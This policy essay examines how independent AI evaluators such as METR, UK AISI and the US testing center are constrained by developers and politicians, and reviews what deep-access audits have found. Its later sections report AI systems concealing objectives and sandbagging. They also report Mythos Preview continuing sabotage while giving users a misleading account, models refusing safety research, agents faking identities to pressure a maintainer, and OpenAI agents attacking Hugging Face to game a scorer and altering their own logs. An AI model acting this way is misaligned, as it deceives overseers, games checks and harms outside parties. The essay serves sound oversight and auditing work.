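A conflict of interest does more damage when the evaluator hides it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, created a difficult mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, point out that OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers. Even if OpenAI never trained a model on them, it could have used scores on the questions to help choose among versions of a model. Epoch AI's *Support us* page now lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

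Evaluators and developers also compete for the same people. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. She explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR needs staff who follow the latest safety research and might otherwise work for a developer. People who have worked at a developer know where to look for problems, but they may still own shares in it. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to soften criticism of it now, as the inspector in Lake Charles did. Waiting periods like those Brundage and colleagues propose would help, but they would also make evaluators' jobs less attractive to people who could go straight to a developer.

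### What evaluators may publish

METR's freedom to publish has grown as it has negotiated better agreements. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an early statement, describes informal pilot tests with no formal commitment from developers to provide access. The terms of three later projects differ considerably:

| Project | Scope | Developer's control over the public report |
|---|---|---|
| Review of safety tests for OpenAI's gpt-oss model, October 2025 | OpenAI's guidelines kept it narrow | OpenAI had to review and approve the report |
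| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Companies could redact or anonymize their own nonpublic information and could withdraw silently, but had no right to approve the report |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI set the dates covered | OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms of the work |

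A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), which discloses this at the top. METR made 17 recommendations about OpenAI's tests of whether a malicious user could make the model dangerous through fine-tuning. An honest reviewer could still do useful work under such an agreement, but readers had no guarantee that OpenAI would have approved a harsher report.

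The agreements behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) removed that veto. METR showed companies a draft a week before publication but did not need their approval to publish it. However, a company that disliked how the work was going could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public. Readers therefore can't tell whether any company besides the four in the report took part and then withdrew.

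METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the option to withdraw silently and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which customers or legislators might have found useful. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account shows that they were wrong. But METR took no payment for this work, so its account is good evidence that dependence on access alone can influence an evaluator.

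A developer that sets the scope of an evaluation can exclude questions from it, even without interfering with the evaluators' answers to the rest. For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. METR gives the agreed period as June 26 to July 13, although almost all the transcripts it reviewed were from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's plans for preventing another incident.

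OpenAI also limited METR's public report to 30 excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. The private report contained more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others in the public version. METR says it knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgment calls.

Confidentiality rules can restrict evaluators between reports too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of nonpublic information. This protects companies' secrets and makes companies more willing to share information, but it also means that an evaluator's public silence about a developer doesn't show that the evaluator has no concerns.

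### Publishing evidence or only a verdict

These restrictions matter more when an evaluator publishes only its conclusion. Suppose an evaluator reports that 14 of 40 volunteers successfully planned a laboratory procedure with a model's help, compared with 8 of 40 without it. Readers have to trust that the evaluator counted honestly, but biologists can argue about whether the task was realistic, and statisticians can estimate how much of the difference might be due to chance. If the evaluator reports only that it examined confidential evidence and considers the risk acceptable, readers also have to trust its methods and judgment.

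A Redwood Research researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as Buck calls the verdict-only approach "evidence-laundering," though he does not mean it as a criticism. He applies the term when a report's conclusion depends on facts the report leaves out. By this standard, METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks relies on private company information, while CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models does not.

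METR and UK AISI also keep some of their own test questions private to prevent cheating. This is easier to justify than hiding a developer's information, but it still stops outsiders from checking whether the questions measure what the evaluators think they measure.

Deep access makes it harder for evaluators to publish the evidence behind their verdicts. Anyone can repeat a black-box test on a released model, but an evaluator can't publish a company's source code or the details of a method for making a toxin. The auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose would publish a level of assurance based on a great deal of private evidence. The more evidence is kept private, the more the public has to rely on the evaluator's independence.

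An evaluator can still make a confidential report more informative by publishing its methods, sample sizes and numerical results, even when it withholds transcripts. METR also states whether redactions removed anything important to its conclusions, which is useful, although METR itself decides what counts as important. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, regarded disclosure of an audit's scope and methods as critical to the audit's credibility.

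Evaluators must also decide what to conclude when a developer withholds information. Buck notes that if evaluators make their best guess, a developer with bad news benefits from hiding it. If they assume the worst, the developer can tell its employees that outsiders don't know what they are talking about. The rating project AI Lab Watch had this problem when it marked Google down on security for disclosing little, and some Google DeepMind staff then found its ratings less credible. An evaluator could avoid much of this problem by publishing two results, one based on what it saw and another that assumes the missing information is bad.

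Losing access would hurt some evaluators less than others. Buck says that exclusion by AI developers would be unfortunate for Redwood but wouldn't threaten its existence, because Redwood doesn't depend heavily on official relationships with them. Organizations with other research to do can therefore be useful second reviewers, even if they lack the staff to run a full evaluation.

### Protecting independence without government staff

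Assigning evaluators to developers should take priority over the other possible protections. Gujarat's auditors, New York's garages and Chile's testing companies all had a reason to be lenient because their customers could choose someone else. A clearinghouse that assigned evaluators would remove that choice, as long as developers couldn't refuse the evaluator or leave the scheme. But only a few firms can do white-box work, so each developer would often get the same evaluators and might still grow close to them.

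A central fund should pay assigned evaluators enough to do the work properly, even if developers provide the money. METR's experience shows that changing who pays isn't enough. An evaluator that takes nothing from a developer may still soften its report to be invited back, so it also needs a legal right to return.

Rechecking would be affordable. If 20 models a year needed the full set of deep tests, repeating one in five would mean four repeat evaluations, at a labor cost of roughly $3 million to $26 million on the earlier estimates. Unlike hundreds of pollution readings, four repeats wouldn't reveal a small bias, but an evaluator that didn't know which evaluations would be repeated would have a reason to be careful with all of them. The second team would need the same access as the first, including to private company records.

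Evaluators and developers should agree on publication rights before the work begins. A developer should be able to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but not criticism, and the report should mark each removal. A public body should receive the unredacted version to check whether the removals were justified. Manheim and colleagues propose an audit standards board, which could write rules like these for every evaluator so that METR and others wouldn't have to negotiate them with each developer.

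None of these protections requires the evaluator to be a government employee. In the Gujarat trial, private firms did the audits and engineers from colleges rechecked them. Barahona and colleagues cite a study of California in which state inspectors rejected more than twice as many cars as private garages did. They attribute the difference to the state inspectors not having to compete for customers, and Chile's private monopolies behaved much like those inspectors. However, only a government can give private evaluators the authority to enter a company that doesn't want them and to stay after they find something embarrassing.

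## Whether government evaluators stay independent of politics

A government that can require access to a model can also interfere with its evaluators' findings. Officials who test models don't need a developer to hire them again, but they work for politicians, who can dismiss them, stop their reports or give their work to another agency. In 2026 the White House took some form of each of these actions with the Commerce Department's testing center.

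### The American testing center in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, became director of the center, then called CAISI. White House officials pushed him out four days later. They were worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, although he had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. It is reasonable to worry about a director examining his former employer's models, but Burns could have recused himself from those tests. Some officials thought the real reason for his removal was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* story.

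Chris Fall replaced Burns. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the center test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements, so all the major American developers were now taking part. Six days later the announcement was gone from the department's website. Reuters could not establish why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). The *Journal* later reported that White House officials had told the center to take it down while they finished an executive order.

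President Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Within about a week, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. The center kept testing, and its private partner Scale AI could still publish the chemistry benchmark they had developed together. On June 26, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House, asking it to let the center publish again as far as possible. He argued that open findings help private researchers, and praised the center's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

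Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. In November the center still had no permanent director.

By October the center had been renamed CAISSI, to match Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence." On October 12 Reuters reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration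 had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office.

Several of these events have innocent explanations. A temporary director may leave on schedule, and a government may hold back announcements while it settles a policy. The halt to publication is harder to explain that way. Officials tied it to carrying out the June order, but the center was still not publishing in November, months after the order's last deadline at the start of August.

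### What Executive Order 14409 does

The order's testing scheme covers hacking ability but not biological weapons or deception. According to the text in the Federal Register, the Treasury, Defense (through the head of the NSA) and Homeland Security (through the head of its cybersecurity agency) run the scheme. They build a classified benchmark and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting officials who include the national cyber director and the science adviser. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention the testing center.

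The same departments design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also help the government choose those partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, and Mondaq describes the shorter window as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

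The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory license, preclearance or permit. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose secrets officials misused would have to sue under some other law.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a release anyway. It used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both worldwide. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for information about the framework, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials worked with Anthropic on security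 in the meantime, so the controls may have had a sound purpose. Even so, they gave other developers a strong reason to volunteer for the next review.

The government finished the framework by its August deadline but kept it from the public. The order classifies the benchmark, but not the framework. A White House official said leaving the framework unclassified didn't oblige the administration to "broadcast" it to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that selected companies saw the final text at a meeting where they could not scan or photograph it.

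An August story, also titled Axios' *Scoop* (2026), describes parts of the framework, citing people briefed on it. The framework reportedly defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part.

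Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1 and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director has refused to produce key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Burying a finding or changing it

The order to stop publishing shows that politicians can easily keep an evaluator's findings from the public. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The center had published by choice, so the White House could stop it without breaking any rule.

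Altering findings would be worse than silence, because readers would believe a false result. Critics told the Associated Press that they feared the White House might alter or mute the center's conclusions to suit the industry. So far there is evidence of silence but not of altered results. But an acting director who hopes to keep the job may interfere without rewriting a report, by choosing an easier test or describing a risk as "moderate" when the staff would have written "high." METR made similar judgment calls to stay on good terms with developers, and a government evaluator has the same reason to stay on good terms with the White House.

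Officials can also mislead the public by choosing which true findings to release. Budd valued the center's reports partly because they compared Chinese models with American ones. Those comparisons may well be accurate, but if the center published the flaws it found in Chinese models and withheld those it found in American ones, readers would get a false picture of which models were dangerous.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

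The US government buys AI models, uses them in military operations and argues with the companies that make them. Its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons began when the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses." After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. He issued the formal determination four days later, on March 3, 2026. The determination allowed the Pentagon to bar Anthropic's products from its own systems and its contractors' work.

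Hegseth relied on two laws for the designation, which Anthropic challenged in two courts. In August a California judge found the designation under one law to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without bad intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority read the second law as not requiring bad intent, while the dissenting judge thought that both laws did.

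Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In October, seventeen former national security officials who had served presidents of both parties supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had decided first and found his reasons afterward, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. Unless the court changes the result, contractors that use Claude in Pentagon work remain at risk.

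An NSA official decides whether Anthropic's next model is a covered frontier model, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which is fighting Anthropic in court. There is no public evidence that the NSA has treated the company unfairly. But Anthropic would struggle to prove unfair treatment, because it would need to compare its treatment with other developers' under a classified benchmark.

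A customer and a safety evaluator can also disagree about what counts as a flaw. The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, and cited cases in which Claude had refused officials' requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had later resolved those problems. A military department that tests a model before buying it has a reason to count refusals as defects, whether they are errors or safeguards working as intended.

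Favoritism is possible too. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent advocate of open models, met Trump and Lutnick the week before the government presented the framework to companies, and that Nvidia staff attended the presentation. Testing an open model before release is especially useful because nobody can recall the weights afterward, and the administration has not published its reasons for excluding these models. The exclusion may have had nothing to do with Nvidia.

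### Results that nobody can check

Secrecy makes both favoritism and honest mistakes harder to find. *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), by an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that outsiders will wonder whether a company's friends or enemies in the White House influenced the government's decision to clear or block its model. Even an honest evaluator would face this suspicion, because it could not show skeptics its evidence.

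Mistakes may be the more common problem. Suppose the NSA's benchmark tests a single AI agent working alone, while the real danger comes from hundreds of agents working together, as in the attack on Hugging Face. A researcher who could read the method would probably notice the gap. OpenAI and the independent evaluators it invited published detailed accounts of that attack about six weeks after it happened. Protect Democracy contrasts this with the government's framework, because nobody outside the process can tell whether the framework tests for the same failure. According to Axios, the framework also has no procedure for companies to report such incidents publicly.

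Congress has little guaranteed access either. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for legislators and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In August, legislators began asking why the testing center had stopped publishing reports, which no law required it to write.

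### What the administration's defenders can say

Closeness to the White House may help the testing center. Its budget is tiny compared with its British counterpart's, and some people told the Associated Press that being close to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Closeness could also make warnings faster. If testers found that a model could disable a power grid, they would want to tell someone who could act that day, without first going through two layers of the Commerce Department. But the center could have a direct line to the White House for emergencies without the White House managing its staff.

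Elected leaders also have a legitimate role in evaluation. They should decide which dangers matter most and what to do about a dangerous model, because voters can hold them responsible for those choices, but they should not decide what a test found. If a president releases a model despite an alarming result, the public can judge that political decision, provided the public or its representatives know about the result.

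Some secrecy about hacking tests is justified. If the NSA published its benchmark, attackers could work out which methods the government can detect, and developers could train their models to pass. Hickok and Londoño both accept this, but they object to hiding information that would not help an attacker, such as the definition of a covered model or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The government could also often publish results later, once the affected companies had fixed the flaws a model had exposed.

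After the June order, OpenAI called for the testing center to have more resources and responsibilities, and the company's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said the center was capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI has seen the center's work up close, so its support is decent evidence that the center is competent. It is weaker evidence that the center is independent, because a developer might prefer a familiar civilian tester to an intelligence agency that could slow its releases. The White House is also under pressure to keep any testing light. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, warned that an overzealous process could delay new models no matter who ran it.

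### How UK AISI compares

UK AISI has a better publication record, even though the law does not protect it. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and ministers could rename, redirect or close it without new legislation.

Ministers have already changed the direction of the UK's AI Safety Institute once. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's parent department also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and in 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using their models in public services. A very critical report on either company's models could embarrass the ministers who signed those agreements.

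Even so, the institute has kept publishing. It was founded under a Conservative government and survived the change to a Labour one in 2024. In December 2025 it released a report on trends across more than 30 models it had tested, and in 2026 it published its findings on Mythos within days. It chooses what to release and withholds sensitive details, so quiet pressure remains possible. But no British order like the one the American center received has become public.

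The two bodies therefore differ more in how politicians have treated them than in their legal position. The American center published useful reports until June 2026, when a few officials told it to stop. A British minister could probably give the British body the same order.

### Laws that would protect a public evaluator

Because the American center has no permanent basis in law, an administration was able to rename it twice and plan to move its leaders without a vote in Congress. A statute could fix the center's mission and place in government and reserve money for it. The statute would also need to specify the center's duties, because an agency established by law may still publish nothing if it isn't required to.

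A duty to publish on a timetable would probably help most. The law could require an unclassified summary within, say, 30 days of a model's release, covering the methods, the main results and anything the evaluators could not test. Officials could still remove dangerous details, but if no summary appeared, everyone would know that someone had stopped it. Staff who disagreed with the summary should be able to attach a dissent.

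The full results could go to the congressional intelligence committees, which already handle classified material. Legislators of the president's own party may not press for embarrassing results, so evaluators should have to send them without being asked. For now, Congress has a reason to ask, because Democrats won both houses in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that their oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

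Fixed terms protect officials less than they appear to. In August 2025 President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after a weak jobs report, although she had more than two years left in a four-year term. The president can fire an official before a term ends unless Congress has also limited the grounds for removal, and the Supreme Court has made such limits much harder to impose.

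The case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, arose after Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court had upheld that rule in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, and Congress used it as a model for other independent agencies. Because the Court ruled for Trump, Congress can no longer use such a rule to protect the heads of an agency that enforces the law.

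The more power Congress gives an AI evaluator over developers, the less it can protect the evaluator from the president. An evaluator that could block a release or order developers to hand over weights would be using the kind of executive power that the president can now claim to control. A director who only ran tests and reported the results would have a better argument for protection, since older decisions let Congress limit the removal of some lower-ranking officers with narrow duties. It is uncertain how much of that argument survives *Slaughter*.

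One way around the problem is to separate testing from enforcement. Representative Morgan Luttrell's ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill, takes this approach to investigating major cyber incidents, including those involving AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a board with no power to regulate. It would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have to publish its criteria for selecting incidents. A similar board could evaluate models and leave another agency to act on the results. The president might still be able to fire its members, but replacing a majority of them would attract more attention than replacing one director.

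Under the American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, the NSA would both test a model and set the conditions for its release. The bill would give mandatory reviews a legal basis, but leave Anthropic dependent on an agency within the department that has blacklisted it. Outside assessors could provide a second opinion, as long as that department did not control their funding.

Congress could also use its own auditors at the GAO. The head of the GAO serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot remove them without Congress. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so the GAO could not give orders to developers. But it could employ a few specialists to repeat some of the testing center's work and tell Congress whether the published summaries were accurate.

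Britain has no equivalent of *Slaughter*, so Parliament could give UK AISI legal powers over developers and protect its leaders at the same time. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the official economic forecasts, is a good model. A 2011 law requires it to report and gives it complete discretion over how it does its work. The chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. The petitions and proposals to put UK AISI on a statutory footing have focused on its power over developers. They should also include similar protection for its leaders, because ministers will have more reason to interfere with an institute that can block a release.

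## What government and private evaluators have found with deep access

Deep access is worth its secrecy, expense and political risk only if it helps evaluators find things that prompting would miss. Some of the best evidence on this comes from auditing games, in which researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask other people to find it without telling them what it is. The researchers can tell when the searchers are wrong because they know the right answer, which nobody knows in advance for a real model.

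### Searching for planted flaws

Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed auditing games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training was scored, then trained it to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

Four teams are too few to establish how much each kind of access contributed. Auditors vary in skill, and nobody can play the same game again after learning the answer. Anthropic avoided both problems by giving the game to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity found the objective 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents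 raised this to 42%. The tools for searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity were key to finding the objective. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse elsewhere, but the result is good evidence that white-box and outside-the-box access helps auditors.

*AuditBench*, the most informative follow-up, is less favorable to white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests or agreeing with users who are wrong. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the investigator's 10 final guesses was right.

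The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools, all black-box tools that used a second AI model to write varied prompts, raised this to between 52% and 58%. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that were fairly easy to audit, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with stronger training against confession.

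Sometimes a white-box tool found the right clue but the investigator did not follow it up. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool flagged internal activity related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a skilled person might have made better use of the clue. Even so, *AuditBench* is a reason to doubt that a team with only a week should spend most of it on a model's internals. The best black-box tools also controlled the model in ways that ordinary chat doesn't allow, so evaluators might still need the developer's cooperation to use them.

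The evidence for fine-tuning is stronger. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether evaluators can catch models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify those two. It could prompt the models and examine their internal activity, but not train them. The team caught one of the two, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest models.

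With permission to train the models and another 80 person-hours, the team classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing. But training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every underperforming model. This training sometimes improved the other models too, so it was a poor way to tell which ones were underperforming. An evaluator deciding whether a model is dangerous may not need to know that, because the main question is what the model can do at full strength. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained by researchers to underperform may be easier to restore than models that learn to do so on their own.

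Fairly simple methods can catch a saboteur model that makes no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. One researcher correctly identified all five within two hours by reading transcripts from an automated auditor. The auditor's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, because the incriminating transcripts got lost among thousands of others, many merely odd. Evaluators therefore need enough skilled people to read what their tools produce.

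### UK AISI's tests of Claude and GPT models

UK AISI has published several results that depended on gray-box access. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. The institute could read the full chains of thought of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, but not those of OpenAI's GPT-5.

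The evaluators found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged some possible attempts, but every one that people checked was a false alarm. But Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, such as research that would make models less autonomous. In 36.3% of the cases where Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before acting, its reasoning included a remark that it might be in a test. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 17.1%. Evaluators who couldn't read the reasoning would probably have missed some of these remarks.

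The institute later tested pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with two older models, in 297 scenarios. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that none of the models started sabotage on its own. When UK AISI gave the models a record of work in which sabotage had already begun, Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

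In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its chain of thought did not match the harmless account it gave the user, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI found this mismatch only because it could compare the reasoning with the output. But all the models could reliably tell these scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they would outside a test. One way to check this would be to suppress that awareness, as Anthropic has done in its own tests.

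Gray-box testing can also cause harm. In late July 2026, UK AISI ran hacking tests with internet access and with the models' misuse filters switched off. It reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 actions outside the assigned task in 10 of them, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, adds that agents created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code.

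UK AISI disclosed the incident about a week later and changed its own testing procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that the models that attacked Hugging Face were also running with reduced safeguards. Both public and private evaluators need a secure place to test models without safeguards.

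The American center's work is harder to judge because some of its testing is classified and the White House has halted publication. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the center's agreements let specialists from across government take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, but outsiders can't see what those specialists found.

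### METR's reviews of developers' risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports relied mainly on outside-the-box access. For the first review, METR (2025) received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. For the next, on Claude Opus 4.6, it received similar documents and answers to more than two dozen questions.

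METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of Opus 4.6 substantially contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible." But it found parts of the argument weak. METR's main worry was that the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognized that it was being tested. METR also thought Anthropic had little evidence on the limits of what the model could do alone.

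That evidence came mostly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. According to the risk report, none of them believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five had originally called this likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. The original answers were in Anthropic's public system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model), so METR did not need deep access to find this weakness.

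In its private answers to METR, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's abilities but slightly more worried about errors in other experiments. METR also dropped an objection after Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 refused safety research less often than the models UK AISI had tested, but readers can't judge that explanation because it was given privately.

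Anthropic revised the report after reading METR's draft, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. The changes improved the written case for safety. Opus 4.6 had already been public for weeks, so the review came too late to inform the decision to release it, though a review at that stage can help with the next model. METR counted the lack of major incidents in those weeks as one reason for its confidence.

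In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of models automating AI research, and again published versions from before and after the company's revisions. Publishing both is good practice because readers can see which criticisms the developer answered.

METR has also tested models directly for its Frontier Risk Report. The four participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The assessment ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026, roughly the minimum of 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend. METR found that the agents often broke their constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks.

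Apollo Research's experiment on o3 is a clearer case of deep access changing a test's result. The researchers would have measured only the lower rate of covert actions if OpenAI had not let them edit the model's reasoning. But OpenAI was a partner in the project, so the result was not a fully independent check on the company.

### The Hugging Face investigation

According to Fortune, OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. When METR investigated the attack with Redwood Research, OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated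 it.

They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had set the agents a series of hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. Many of the agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

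This finding depended on the chains of thought. Anyone who saw only the agents' actions might well have concluded that they wanted to steal the answers. The reasoning also showed that agents recognized the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset considered tampering with records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries. All the alterations METR found were small experiments, though it could not rule out better-hidden alterations.

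Extra time and data improved the investigation considerably. OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises, and at first the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR reported the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a much fuller set. METR then expanded and revised its report. For example, METR had thought that a term in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, but learned on the third visit that the term was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work. If the investigation had ended after two days, METR might have published a mistaken account of how the agents organized themselves.

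There was far too much material for three people to read, so METR had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted for about 5% of the activity in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. A government evaluator would also have needed AI help with this much material. Using a different developer's model would be safer, but the first developer would have to allow the transcripts to leave its servers.

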